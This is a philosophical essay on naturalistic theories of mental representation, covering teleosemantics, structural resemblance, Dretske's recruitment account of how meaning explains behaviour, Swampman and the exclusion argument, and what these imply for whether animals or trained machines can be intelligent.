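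The philosopher Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimu to make a related point. A mutation makes them enjoy seeing red, so each morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's theory, the state that red produces in a kimu means that the place is free of snorf. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would run eagerly into a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag there. Millikan accepts this result, arguing that what a state represents can differ from the property that causes it, since otherwise no animal could represent something as nourishing.

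Papineau begins with desires. He takes the content of a desire to be the result that selection favoured it for producing, and the content of a belief to be the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desire. If a man's desire for food and one of his beliefs together send him to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. This account has difficulty with desires that nobody has had before, such as a desire to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. Papineau could answer that familiar concepts can combine into new desires. In 1998 he doubted that creatures without separate beliefs and desires, such as the toad, had states with determinate contents. In 2016 he extended his theory to these creatures, tying content to the condition that lets the behaviour achieve its function, which for a toad would presumably be the presence of food.

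Karen Neander looks instead at how the visual system produces the state. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some animals have it. The toad's eyes respond to size, shape and movement but not to nutritional value, so its visual system has the function of firing in response to small, dark, moving things, and the firing means that such a thing is present. Light reaching the eye also causes the firing, but Neander excludes it because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round. On this theory the toad hasn't misrepresented the pellet, but errors are still possible. For example, a frog with a damaged thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

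The answer "fly" also has defenders. Manolo Martínez argued in 2013 that the state represents the natural kind that explains why the right size, colour, movement and nourishment so often occur together, so its content is roughly "there's a fly". Nicholas Agar had earlier combined the candidates into "small, dark, moving frog food".

Collier argues that the T5.2 cells have two contents. "Worm-shaped thing" explains how the visual circuit works, including why it responds to the red earthworm. "Prey" explains why trying to catch the object is appropriate. This helps the representational view, which needs contents that explain behaviour. The drawback is that when the toad snaps at a red earthworm, the same firing is correct if it means "worm-shaped thing" and incorrect if it means "prey".

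These philosophers largely agree about the toad's nerves, diet and ancestry, so further experiments on toads are unlikely to settle the matter. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* says the indeterminacy problem played a leading role in spreading the idea that the whole project might fail. Some theorists are less worried. Bergman argued in 2021 that the toad's kind of indeterminacy probably doesn't extend to human beliefs and is mild, rather like vagueness. The word "bald" is vague, for example, because nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but it certainly applies to some men.

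In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) draws a more radical conclusion from a coin detector. An American drinks machine enters a certain state when it receives a quarter. Someone ships it to Panama, where it accepts a local coin of the same size, weight and metal. Dennett argues that the machine has correctly detected the Panamanian coin if someone chose it for that job, and has otherwise mistaken the coin for a quarter. He thinks there is no deeper fact to discover. Most philosophers would accept this for a drinks machine, but Dennett thinks the same is true of people, which Dretske and Fodor deny.

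The representational view could survive some indeterminacy. If the toad's state means something roughly like "food" or "small moving thing", the toad meets the first condition even if no theorist can specify that meaning exactly. The problem would be more serious if the same indeterminacy affected every human thought, because it would then be hard to say which content explained an action.

### Structural correspondence

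A map gets its accuracy from a pattern. The places on it stand in relations that match the relations between real places, and on structural theories some internal states represent in a similar way. Gładziejewski (2015), in *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, uses a definition from Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie. Let *V* be a set of objects in the vehicle and *R*ᵥ a set of relations between them. Let *O* be a set of objects in the world and *R*ₒ a set of relations between those. The two systems resemble each other structurally if, for at least some of the objects and relations, each member of *V* pairs with one member of *O* and each relation in *R*ᵥ pairs with one relation in *R*ₒ, so that

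whenever a relation in *R*ᵥ holds between objects in *V*, its partner in *R*ₒ holds between the corresponding objects in *O*.

On the walker's map, three dots might pair with the station, the bridge and the hospital, and "left of" might pair with "west of". If the bridge dot is left of the station dot, the bridge should be west of the station. The dots needn't look like the places they stand for, and the map can leave out most of the town.

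Explaining meaning by resemblance allows for error, since a map can put a bridge in the wrong place. But resemblance is too common to give a state meaning by itself. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, points out that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some group of nerve cells in your brain, but the map obviously doesn't represent them. Everything also resembles itself perfectly, although most things don't represent themselves.

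Something therefore has to pick out the resemblances that matter. In the account that Morgan attributes to the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, a representation must match the structure of its target, be influenced by changes in the target, and be able to guide behaviour towards it. A rat's internal map represents the rat's surroundings, and not a group of stars with the same arrangement, because the surroundings shaped the map and the rat uses it to get around.

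Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory combines structure with function. A system must reliably produce some outcome from a range of inputs, and natural selection, learning or the system's own survival must have stabilised that outcome. Its internal parts must also stand in a relation to the world that the system can exploit, either a correlation or a structural correspondence.

The toad has to aim its tongue, so its states must vary with the position of the target, and neighbouring positions should produce neighbouring states. That correspondence could fix where the toad represents something as being, but not what it represents as being there, because a pattern of positions would match flies, food and moving specks equally well. To settle what is represented, a structural theorist has to bring in use or history, and that reopens the teleosemantic dispute. Shea's way of fixing content resembles Millikan's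 and Papineau's, which suggests that he too would have to deal with the infected fly and the crow.

### Ramsey's demand

All these theories aim to explain what a representation means. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) argues that philosophers had paid too little attention to whether the states function as representations at all. He holds that anyone who says a system contains representations must explain how a physical state in it serves as one, which he calls the job description challenge.

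Morgan illustrates the challenge with a kidney. If a scientist said that kidneys use representations to filter blood, you would ask what the representations did. A description of filters and hormones might explain the filtering completely, in which case the word "representation" would add nothing. In his opening chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey complains that many scientists use the word to mean little more than an inner state with effects.

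Ramsey's main target is the state that fires when some condition is present and sets off a response. He calls this state a receptor, and it is much like Dretske's indicator. He thinks such states work as causal relays. The toad's T5.2 cells look like a good example. When prey appears, the cells fire and the tongue shoots out. We can describe each step without mentioning meaning, just as we can with the kidney.

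Ordinary representations have users. Ramsey imagines driftwood that happens to wash up in the form of a map to a nearby lake. It represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. But an internal representation can't depend on a little person in the head who reads it, because that person would need internal representations too. Ramsey therefore looks for mechanisms that can use a representation without understanding it, and he finds them in systems with internal models that share the structure of what they model.

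One of his examples is a car with no driver that has to get through an S-shaped track. As the car moves forward, a rudder slides along an S-shaped groove inside the car and turns the front wheels. The car gets through only because the groove has the same shape as the track, even though nobody reads the groove.

### Gładziejewski's four conditions

Gładziejewski tries to turn Ramsey's demand into a specification. He offers four conditions that together are enough to make a mechanism representational.

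**Resemblance** requires that the representational vehicle share structure with its target, and that the mechanism's success depend on that shared structure. The groove meets this condition, since the car crashes if you change the shape of either the groove or the track.

**Action guidance** requires another part of the mechanism to use the vehicle to adapt its own behavior to outside conditions. The car's steering mechanism isn't in contact with the track, so it relies on the groove.

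These conditions alone would count too many things as representations. A key opens a lock only if its shape matches, but it would be strange to say that the key represents the lock. Gładziejewski therefore adds **decouplability**, meaning that the vehicle can do its work without a causal connection to its target. In the weak form, which is all he requires, neither the vehicle nor the part that uses it is causally connected to the target. The groove meets this standard, although the car as a whole is on the track. In the strong form, the whole system can be disconnected from the target. Gładziejewski's example is a car that tries out different grooves on a miniature car and track inside it before it sets off.

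**Error detection** requires that the system can discover when its representation is wrong. An animal can't compare its representation with the world directly, but it can notice that an action has failed. The simple car would crash if its groove were wrong, but nothing in Ramsey's description would register the crash as a failure, so the car seems not to meet this requirement.

The toad fits the conditions less well than the car. Its T5.2 cells guide action, and their response to position may give them a little structure. But they ordinarily fire because the prey is in view, so even the weak form of decoupling seems to be missing. The toad would also need some way to register a missed or unpleasant meal as a sign of error. It may still have representations, because Gładziejewski says that his conditions are not individually necessary. He thinks that "representation", like "game", probably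 has no strict definition. A system that meets all four conditions closely resembles the clear cases, and one that misses two may be borderline.

Morgan doubts that Ramsey's distinction can do even this much. He argues that receptors and structural representations are the same thing when carefully defined. This is plausible because a fuel gauge responds to the petrol like a receptor but also has structure, since the order of its needle positions matches the order of fuel levels. Morgan adds that plants contain structural representations. If he is right, structure may show that a state is a representation without showing that it belongs to a mind. He suggests that philosophers should study the models behind memory and imagination, which people can use when what they are thinking about is absent.

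### How the theory changes who can be intelligent

The first condition can be very easy or very hard to meet, depending on the theory behind it. Millikan's theory makes it easy. She holds that a flow of adrenaline represents a situation that calls for strenuous activity, because adrenaline's function is to prepare the body for such situations. Kim Sterelny worried that saliva would represent food on Millikan's theory, and Colin Allen and Marc Hauser worried that some interactions between trees would have content. Even on Shea's stricter theory, a plant may meet the condition. Shea requires a range of inputs, so a plant whose flowers close only in response to temperature fails that requirement, but one whose flowers also close in response to light meets it.

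A defender of the representational view can accept all of this, since the view doesn't treat meaning as sufficient for intelligence. But if glands and trees meet the first condition, it doesn't exclude much. Almost any machine shaped by natural selection, learning or design would meet it too, so the argument against inferring intelligence from behaviour would have to depend on the second condition.

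We could instead require more. If we made Gładziejewski's four conditions compulsory, which he doesn't recommend, the toad would probably fail them. That might be acceptable, since its snap is somewhat like the knee-jerk reflex. Dretske's 1986 requirement is harder to accept, because it also rules out innate perception. A newborn animal that could see a cliff edge and stop might represent nothing until it had learned some new way of detecting edges. We could relax the requirement for perception and keep it for thought, but then a theory of content would need a way to separate the two.

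Choosing a theory by first deciding which creatures are intelligent would be circular if we want the theory to help us decide about unfamiliar ones. It is safer to test a theory on cases that people already agree about, such as adult humans and kidneys, and then accept what it implies for toads.

### Swampman

Theories that rely on history have a stranger consequence. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a swamp and accidentally produced an exact physical copy of him. Swampman walks and talks just like Davidson, and Davidson's friends can't tell the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the standard historical account his parts have no functions. On the usual teleosemantic theories, his brain states therefore mean nothing. He has no beliefs about philosophy and doesn't even see trees as trees. If intelligence requires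 meaningful states, then on these theories he isn't intelligent.

Most people find that hard to believe. These three claims can't all be true: intelligence requires states with meaning, meaning requires the right history, and Swampman is intelligent from the moment he appears. The example alone doesn't show which to reject. Critics of teleosemantics reject the claim about history, but someone who already doubted the representational view could accept that claim and conclude that intelligence doesn't require meaning.

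Millikan and Neander argue that a Swampman with thoughts is impossible, however natural the idea seems, just as water that isn't H₂O is impossible although people in 1700 could easily have imagined it. Dretske adds an example in which a storm in a junkyard accidentally assembles a copy of his old Toyota Tercel. The needle of the copy's "fuel gauge" doesn't move with the amount of petrol. Nobody designed this gauge to measure anything, so it hasn't failed at anything, even though we are tempted to call it broken.

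The comparison with the car is persuasive about functions but less so about minds. Many philosophers think an exact copy of Davidson would have the same conscious experiences as Davidson. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and that looks like a state with content. Dretske denies that Swampman is conscious, while Neander and Papineau deny that consciousness requires genuine content. Anyone who found the original result hard to accept would have to concede something further to accept either reply.

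Papineau also replies that teleosemantics concerns the actual world, where no Swampman exists, so the mere possibility of a thinking Swampman is harmless. But this reply creates a problem for anyone who wants to claim, as Grzankowski seems to, that every possible intelligent thing must have meaningful states. We couldn't use a theory of how meaning arises in actual animals to work out what a merely possible creature lacked. Peter Schulte also argues that if a Swampman could have thoughts without the right history, then having thoughts can't consist in having that history.

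A compromise position allows Swampman's states to acquire meaning after his creation. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) describes him at the moment he is created, with his arm moving to wave away a fly. Before he has had any contact with his surroundings, nothing ties his states to them. An instant later, if there really is a fly, he follows it with his eyes and keeps waving. Lalor argues that the states controlling his movements are by then about the fly, because their match with it is now a reason why the behaviour continues. Shea is more cautious. Landau and Keren report his view that Swampman's states gain content once Swampman has interacted with his environment and learned from feedback. The same reasoning would allow a trained machine to have meaningful states without an evolutionary past.

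## The second condition: Dretske's account of how meaning explains behaviour

A state in an animal's brain might mean "fruit" without that meaning helping to explain why the animal reaches for the fruit. Dretske illustrated this with a soprano whose voice shatters a glass. In Grzankowski's version, she is singing a word that means love. The glass would still have shattered if the same sound had meant something else, and it would have survived if she had sung about love at a lower pitch, so the sound's meaning doesn't help to break the glass.

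Dretske also compared beliefs to coins in a vending machine. Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Robot Intentionality IV*, another set of course notes, lays out the comparison. A coin's size, weight and electrical characteristics are intrinsic to it, but its value depends on the economy around it. The machine responds only to the intrinsic properties, so a worthless metal slug with the right ones will buy a drink. Brain states seem similar. Their electrical and chemical properties act on nerves and muscles, while their meaning depends on their relations to things outside the head. If nothing in the brain can detect meaning, just as nothing in the machine can detect value, then nobody, including human beings, meets the second condition.

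Dretske found this result unacceptable. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes him as writing in 1989 that a theory of meaning that gives meaning no causal relevance "can be rejected at the outset". In his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, he had proposed a theory meant to give meaning a causal role without supposing that it physically acts on nerve cells.

### Behaviour as a process

Dretske begins by changing what needs to be explained. *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation* (Lockery and Stich, 1989) illustrates his idea with a rat. If an experimenter lifts the rat's paw, the paw moves, but the rat hasn't done anything. When the rat presses a lever, something inside the rat makes the paw move. Dretske identifies the rat's behaviour with this whole process. If *S* is the internal state and *A* is the movement, the behaviour is *S*'s producing *A*, and *A* is only the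 final stage.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, finds some support for this distinction in ordinary questions, although he rejects Dretske's theory. "Why did your arm move?" asks about an event, and a neuroscientist could answer by describing signals in the nerves. "Why did you move your arm?" seems to ask about a process that starts with you.

A process can have two kinds of cause. The triggering cause sets it off at a particular time. The structuring cause is whatever set up the system so that this trigger has this effect. In Dretske's example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), moving a computer's mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. With different software, the same hand movement might have scrolled the page.

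His best-known example is a thermostat. When the room cools, a strip made of two metals bends until it closes a circuit, which turns on the boiler. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause. But someone could have wired the same strip to another device. Lockery and Stich imagine visiting a friend whose thermostat opens the garage door on warm days. You could trace the current from the strip to the door's motor and still wonder why anyone had connected them. Your friend might have done it to cool the house, to let the dog out, or as a joke.

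In an ordinary thermostat, the engineer connected the strip to the boiler because the strip's bending indicates the temperature. A strip that bent at random would have been useless. So the fact that the strip indicates the temperature explains why its bending turns on the boiler, although this fact isn't an extra force acting on the switch. Similarly, a coin's value can't move a lever in the vending machine, but the manufacturer built the machine to accept discs of that size and weight because they were worth money.

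Dretske applies the distinction to people too. A duke stands up because the queen enters the room. Her entrance triggers his standing by making him believe that she has come in. The structuring cause explains why this belief makes him stand instead of, say, wave. When we ask for someone's reasons, Dretske says, we are "always looking for a structuring cause".

### How an animal learns to reach for fruit

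The thermostat isn't intelligent, and Dretske doesn't think it has reasons. Its metal strip means something only because an engineer had beliefs about metals and wanted a warm house. In an essay that Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi quotes, he compares explaining the mind to writing a recipe. A recipe for thought can't include somebody else's thoughts, just as a recipe for candy can't list candy as an ingredient.

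Grzankowski's example of a fruit-picking animal shows how this can happen without an engineer. *S* is the brain state that goes with fruit overhead, and *F* is the presence of that fruit. At first *S* has no particular effect on the animal's arm. The animal sometimes happens to raise its arm, and it gets food if *S* is present and nothing if it isn't. These rewards gradually strengthen the connection between *S* and reaching, until *S* works as a switch that makes the arm go up. Dretske calls this process recruitment.

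If *S* had gone with bare branches instead, reaching in its presence would have brought no food, and *S* wouldn't have become the switch. The fact that *S* indicates fruit therefore helps to explain why *S* causes reaching. Dretske holds that *S* acquires the function of indicating fruit at the point where this fact begins to explain the connection, and so comes to represent fruit. Ludwig states the resulting definition, which in the letters used here is:

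*S* represents *F* if and only if the system recruited *S* to cause some movement because *S* indicated *F*.

If a red balloon later gets caught in the branches and sets off *S*, the animal will reach for it, and *S* will have misrepresented the balloon as fruit. No engineer or observer had to assign *S* this meaning, so Dretske counts the meaning as original rather than derived. The same learning process also gives *S* its influence over the arm. The theory's main attraction is that this one process is supposed to satisfy both conditions of the representational view.

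A belief about fruit won't move an animal that has just eaten, so Dretske also needs an account of desire. He identifies a basic desire for some reward with the tendency to form connections of this kind when a movement brings that reward. The animal reaches because *S* represents fruit and because the animal wants fruit, and both facts help explain how it came to be wired as it is.

Lockery and Stich compare recruitment with a process observed in experiments on *Aplysia*, a sea slug that pulls in its gill when something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout. More than twenty sensory cells respond to this touch and connect directly to the motor cells that withdraw the gill. Experimenters shocked the slug's tail whenever one of these sensory cells was active. Afterwards that cell produced a stronger withdrawal, while another sensory cell, whose activity they hadn't paired with the shock, did not.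 The change took place at the junction between the sensory cell and the motor cell.

Each sensory cell indicates touch on a certain patch of the siphon, so the cell that gains influence is the one indicating the touch that comes before a shock. The match with Dretske's theory isn't perfect. The learning strengthened an existing connection, whereas the engineer wires a thermostat from scratch. The slug also received the shock whatever it did, unlike the animal that gets fruit only by reaching. Lockery and Stich argue that neither difference matters, because in both cases which indicator gains control depends on what it indicates.

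### Why learning and not evolution

Natural selection also favours useful connections between internal states and movements, without any engineer. Yet Dretske doesn't think a purely inherited connection gives an animal reasons for what it does. He thinks natural selection explains what a population is like, but not why a particular animal's state causes a particular movement.

An orchestra's auditions explain why all its violinists can play, but they don't explain why Maria, one of them, can play. She can play because she practised. Similarly, selection may explain why a forest is full of animals that reach when *S* occurs. But in each animal, the genes built the connection, and they would have built it even if *S* had stopped correlating with fruit the week before that animal was born. An animal that learns the connection, by contrast, has to encounter the correlation itself.

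*Meaning, Functions, and the Promise of Indicator Semantics* (Richardson, 1996) gives the example of an owl turning its head towards a sound. Some cells in the owl's midbrain fire only when a sound comes from a particular region of space, and their signals pass to another area that helps to turn the head towards it. The cells indicate where the sound is, and they control a movement that suits what they indicate. On Dretske's theory, the owl may turn its head for a reason if its own successes and failures shaped the connection between the cells and the movement, but not if its genes fixed that connection completely.

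The obvious objection is that this leaves out too much. Newborn animals have some impressive abilities, and it seems odd to say that a chick that needed a week of practice to peck accurately has a reason to peck, while one that pecks accurately on its first day does not. One reply is to accept this result and class these early abilities with the knee jerk, which intelligent creatures also have. That is easier to accept for simple, rigid responses than for an imaginary creature born able to hold a conversation.

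McNamara's distinction in *Comments on can intelligence be artificial?* offers another reply. An animal might be born with *S* already connected to its arm, and *S* might come to mean "fruit" only as the animal lives among fruit trees. The meaning could then help explain why the connection lasts, though not why it was there to begin with. One could also question the comparison with the orchestra, because selection over many generations affects which combinations of genes arise at all, so it may partly explain why this particular animal has its connection. Grzankowski seems to side with the more generous view, since he mentions both learning in the individual and adaptation in the population in explaining how a state can acquire original meaning.

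Many theorists of content believe that evolution can give a state the function of indicating something. If so, the stricter view implies that an animal with only innate responses could satisfy the representational view's first condition but fail the second. The animal's states would mean something, but their meaning wouldn't explain its behaviour.

### Explaining the wiring and explaining the act

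In *Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (1991), Jaegwon Kim places Dretske in a tradition associated with Donald Davidson, on which a person's reasons explain an action by causing it. Kim treats how states with content can be causes as the central problem for Dretske, and it isn't obvious that Dretske has solved it. Suppose the animal learned to reach last spring and reaches again this morning. The learning explains why *S* and reaching are connected, but that connection has been in place for months. This morning, it is enough that *S* occurs and the signals travel down the nerves, so the meaning of *S* doesn't seem to contribute anything further.

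Dretske can answer that this morning's behaviour is *S*'s producing *A*, and that the learning explains why *S* produces *A*. A cause doesn't have to be recent, since a man may limp today because he broke his leg as a boy. The answer also deals well with mistakes. An animal moved to a forest where *S* occurs with wasps' nests will reach for the nests. We can explain this by saying that *S* still represents fruit, because that is what it indicated when the animal learned to reach.

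The difficulty returns if we imagine an accidental copy of the animal, like Swampman. The copy would reach for the same fruit at the same moment, although on Dretske's theory its *S* means nothing. Removing the meaning leaves the movement unchanged, as it did with the soprano and the glass. Dretske can reply that he was explaining why *S* causes the movement, not the movement itself, and that the copy needs a different explanation because its wiring is an accident. This reply is consistent, but it will disappoint anyone who hoped that what the animal now believes would make a difference to what it now does.

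Ludwig makes a similar point about people. He argues that if you became convinced that someone, perhaps yourself, had existed for exactly five minutes, you would still explain what this person did by citing beliefs and desires, so those explanations can't be about the distant past. A philosopher who denies that Swampman has thoughts will also deny that the five-minute-old person has them. Ludwig anticipates this objection and replies that the person could have existed for thirty years, as long as they didn't acquire their dispositions through recruitment. He admits that this is an appeal to intuition and doesn't rest his case on it.

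*Dretske and the causality of reasons* rejects a different part of the theory, the assumption that reasons have to be causes. English uses "because" both for the thermostat that reacts to the cold and for the duke who stands up for the queen. Dutch has one conjunction, *doordat*, that fits only the thermostat, and another, *aangezien*, that fits only the duke. The article concludes that Dretske mistook two relations for one. The argument isn't very strong, because a language could easily have a special word for one kind of cause. But it does bring out a real difference, which is that the duke can consider whether to stand. The idea of a structuring cause doesn't explain what considering is.

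### Past correlation or present meaning

The objection Ludwig regards as deeper concerns the order of events. *S* indicates fruit, the animal gets fruit when it reaches, and *S* comes to control the arm. *S* acquires the function of indicating fruit, and with it a meaning, only after this has happened. *S* already causes reaching by the time it has a meaning, so its meaning can't be what made it do so. *S* came to cause reaching because it had indicated fruit, which isn't the same as representing it.

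Ludwig also puts the objection as a piece of logic. Dretske wants to say:

*S* causes *A* because *S* represents *F*.

Ludwig replaces "*S* represents *F*" with Dretske's own definition, in a slightly simplified form:

*S* causes *A* because (*S* causes some movement because *S* indicated *F*).

Reaching is a movement, so whatever explains why *S* causes reaching should also explain why *S* causes some movement or other. The statement in brackets would therefore have to explain why *S* causes some movement. But according to that statement, the explanation is instead that *S* indicated *F*. Similarly, if a window broke because a stone hit it, the stone's impact explains the break, not the fact that the impact explains it.

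Dretske could avoid this by dropping the part about recruitment and saying that *S* represents whatever it indicated in the past. Meaning could then explain the wiring. But almost everything that has existed for any length of time, including tree rings and puddles, has indicated something, so almost everything would represent. Ludwig presents this as a dilemma. The definition either picks out a reasonable number of representations, which can't explain behaviour, or picks out something that can explain behaviour but that nearly everything has.

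When Ludwig presented an earlier version of his paper in 1991, Dretske replied that meanings can still be relevant as pointers to the real causes. A comparison with scars makes this reply more attractive. If you ask a friend why he has a white line on his hand and he says it's a scar, you learn that a wound caused it, because scars come from wounds. Similarly, "it reached because it thought there was fruit" might point to the animal's past dealings with fruit. Ludwig answers that we could then mention the past correlation directly, and that a pointer isn't a cause. He seems right about the second point. Pointing to a cause may be enough for an explanation, but Dretske had set out to show that meaning is causally relevant, and by that standard he concedes a lot.

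Richardson accepts the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's charge that the theory is circular, and tries to repair the theory with what he calls a "standby function". Any such repair would need to give *S* some function before it begins to control the arm, without also giving every puddle a function.

A defender could instead look at what happens after recruitment. Connections weaken if they stop leading to reward, so the animal keeps reaching when *S* occurs because reaching keeps producing fruit. By this stage, *S* does represent fruit. Grzankowski seems to have this in mind when he writes that a system continues to use a state because the state stands for something. On this version, *S* still controls the arm today partly because it correctly represented fruit yesterday, so the representation comes before the behaviour it helps to explain. A critic can still say that it was enough for *S*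 to occur in the presence of fruit yesterday, whether or not we call that a correct representation.

In *The structuring causes of behavior*, Hofmann and Schulte (2014) agree with Ludwig that facts about information are better candidates for structuring causes than facts about meaning. But they go further and argue that the real structuring causes are facts about which conditions occurred together, rather than facts about information.

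A variation on the fruit-picking animal shows why this is plausible. Suppose that in another animal *S* occurs at random, but by luck there was fruit overhead all thirty times that *S* occurred and the animal reached. The animal got its thirty meals and *S* became a switch, just as before. Yet *S* never indicated fruit, since a coincidence isn't a reliable correlation. The sea slug suggests the same thing. The sensory cell's activity together with the shock strengthened the junction, so the junction would presumably have changed in the same way if an electrode had set off the cell and nothing had touched the siphon.

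Dretske's best answer is probably that a coincidental correlation wouldn't last. A random state would soon occur under bare branches, where reaching would bring nothing, and its connection to reaching would fade. A reliable correlation explains why *S* and fruit kept occurring together, and so why the connection formed and survived, which thirty separate coincidences wouldn't explain. Information therefore helps explain the behaviour indirectly, by explaining how *S* came to control it. This answer doesn't give meaning the same role, because on Dretske's definition *S* acquires meaning only after it has taken control.

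### Beliefs that can lead to anything

The animal's state has one function, which is to make the arm go up, but a human belief can have many different effects. Ludwig considers the belief that you have insulted him. It might lead him to return the insult, hit you, plot your downfall or do nothing, depending on his temper and his other beliefs and desires. Next week the same belief might have a different effect. If a belief gets its meaning by coming to cause a particular movement, that meaning can't explain all the other things the belief may lead to.

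A natural reply is that learning gives the state a more complicated role, in which it produces different movements in combination with different states. Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could bring this about. A reward strengthens whatever has just happened, and he finds it puzzling how it could give a state a role that depends on its own meaning and on the meanings of many others. Part of this looks less puzzling now than it did in 1993, because training an artificial neural network adjusts many connections at once, and the effect of any one internal state comes to depend on the others. But learning responds only to the signals that reach the system, so it still isn't obvious how it could fit a state's role to a distant fact rather than to the signals that usually accompany that fact.

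Lockery and Stich raise a related problem about how specific beliefs are. Monarch butterflies contain a foul-tasting substance from the plants they feed on, and a bird that eats one soon learns to avoid them. The bird also avoids viceroys, which Lockery and Stich describe as harmless, because they look so similar. Seeing either butterfly now produces a state in the bird that makes it keep away. The bird learned this only from foul-tasting monarchs, so on Dretske's rule the state should represent only foul-tasting monarchs.

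But suppose a rat gets food for pressing a lever only when a light is on, and even then only some of the time. By the same rule, the rat's state should represent only those flashes of light that went with food. Lockery and Stich think the rat has plainly learned about the light, since it presses at every flash. Saying instead that the bird's state represents everything that sets it off would bring back Fodor's disjunction problem. Hofmann and Schulte similarly argue that, to serve as structuring causes, meanings would have to be so finely divided that the result is "deeply counterintuitive".

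For people the problem is worse, because a slight difference in meaning can change what someone does. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry, but he didn't believe that his mother would be, though they were the same woman. Any state that reliably went with the presence of Jocasta also went with the presence of his mother, so we can't use correlation and reward to tell whether he was thinking of her as Jocasta or as his mother. Only the first explains why he married her. A defender of Dretske would have to say that richer beliefs get their precision from their connections with one another, which goes well beyond the theory of recruitment.

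Lockery and Stich nevertheless think Dretske found something valuable. A complete description of the nervous system won't explain why one rat presses the lever when the light comes on and its identical twin doesn't. For that we need to know each rat's history and which things occurred together in its surroundings. Lockery and Stich leave open whether such explanations involve meaning in any richer sense. That is a fair assessment of the theory as a whole, because Dretske shows how facts about the outside world can explain why an internal state controls behaviour, but not that the state's own meaning can explain it.

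Dretske's theory implies that being built by engineers does not by itself prevent a trained machine from having original meaning. Training can recruit an internal state because of what it indicates, much as learning does in an animal. To show that this has happened in a particular network, researchers would have to establish what a state correlates with, that the network uses the state, and that training gave it that use because of the correlation. Even then, the objections about past correlation and present meaning would apply to the machine as much as to the animal.

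## Whether meaning does any causal work

Dretske's theory is one attempt to show how content could affect behaviour. A more general argument challenges every such attempt, because it relies on two widely held ideas: that physical causes are enough to produce any bodily movement, and that what a mental state means depends partly on things outside the body. If the argument is sound, content is epiphenomenal (it exists but has no effects of its own), and neither humans nor machines would meet the second condition.

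### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed what philosophers call the exclusion argument, which concerns the mind in general. Applied to content, it runs as follows:

1. Every bodily movement has a sufficient physical cause.
2. The content of a mental state isn't part of that physical cause, because content depends on things outside the body.
3. Bodily movements don't routinely have two separate causes, each of them sufficient.
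4. Therefore content doesn't cause bodily movements.

Suppose a woman reaches for a glass of water. A physiologist could in principle trace the movement back from her arm muscles through the motor nerves to her brain, and explain every step without referring to what any brain state means.

Externalism is the claim that content depends on the outside world. Hilary Putnam defended it in 1975 by imagining a planet where the clear liquid in the rivers is a substance called XYZ instead of H₂O. A woman there might have a brain in exactly the same state as someone on Earth, but her thoughts would be about XYZ. She would still move her arm in the same way. Jackson (1995), in *Why mental explanations are physical explanations*, compares this to raising a hand, which is a bid at an auction and a request to speak in a classroom, but may mean nothing when someone stretches in bed.

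An event can have two separate causes that are each sufficient, as when a firing squad kills a man with two bullets and either would have been enough. But it would be a strange coincidence if everything people did had two sufficient causes.

One response is to identify the woman's belief with a state of her brain. Her belief then causes her to reach, since the brain state does. But it might do so because of its electrical properties and not because it is about water. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* distinguishes eight kinds of epiphenomenalism, based on whether all mental states and properties lack effects or only some do, whether they lack all effects or only physical ones, and whether they have no causal role in any sense or just none in the sense that matters. The worry about content is one of the milder kinds, since beliefs would still cause actions, but not because of their content.

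Jackson points out that if a defender of content rejects externalism, it becomes mysterious how an internal state came to be about anything. Theories that explain content by correlation, evolutionary history or structural correspondence make content depend on the outside world, so anyone who accepts one of them can't easily reject externalism.

The easier idea to question is that a thing's effects depend only on what it is like inside. A pan heats up partly because it is close to a flame, and closeness is a relation. However, the pan is close to the flame while it heats up, whereas content may depend on events long ago or on something a thousand miles away.

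*It Is What You Think* (Lalor, 1997) argues that such distant relations can still matter. Lalor imagines Theo, who wants briquettes for his grill. Theo doesn't know what briquettes are made of, but he finds a dealer in the phone book and buys the right thing. In a community that used the word for a different product, he would have wanted and bought that product instead. If Theo's behaviour is buying briquettes, and not just moving his fingers and legs, it depends on the same outside relations that give his desire its content. A critic can answer that Theo would make the same movements in both communities and that the different dealers account for the different purchases. Lalor's argument therefore works only if we describe behaviour in terms of the things it is directed at.

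Figdor questions the contrast between content and the properties of the brain. Neuroscientists may classify some neural structures partly by reference to the thinker's environment. If so, those structures also depend on the outside world, and this dependence can't justify denying causal effects to content but not to the structures. Figdor concludes only that a computational account of the mind is compatible with content having effects.

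### Largo's second argument

In *Rethinking intelligence*, Largo argues against the representational view from the claim that contents never causally explain behaviour. If intelligence required them to, he argues, it would be an incoherent concept, "not even applicable to humans". He takes this as a reason to drop the requirement.

The word "incoherent" is too strong. The premises imply that nothing is intelligent, but a concept can be coherent and apply to nothing. Chemists who believed that burning things released a substance called phlogiston were wrong, but they weren't contradicting themselves. This hardly weakens Largo's argument, since no defender of the representational view wants to say that human beings are unintelligent.

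Largo's claim that contents never causally explain behaviour needs more support. He cites Baysan when he calls contents "mere epiphenomena", but Baysan's paper is a poor source for this. Baysan isn't an epiphenomenalist, and argues only that most kinds of epiphenomenalism do less damage to free agency and self-knowledge than philosophers fear. Baysan also sees no motivation for denying a causal role to all mental content. The usual argument for doing so applies only to content that depends on the outside world, but Largo's premise covers all content.

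Largo assumes that people are intelligent and that content has no effects, and concludes that intelligence doesn't require content to have effects. Even if that reasoning is valid, a defender of the representational view can agree that people are intelligent, assume that intelligence does require content to have effects, and conclude that some contents have them.

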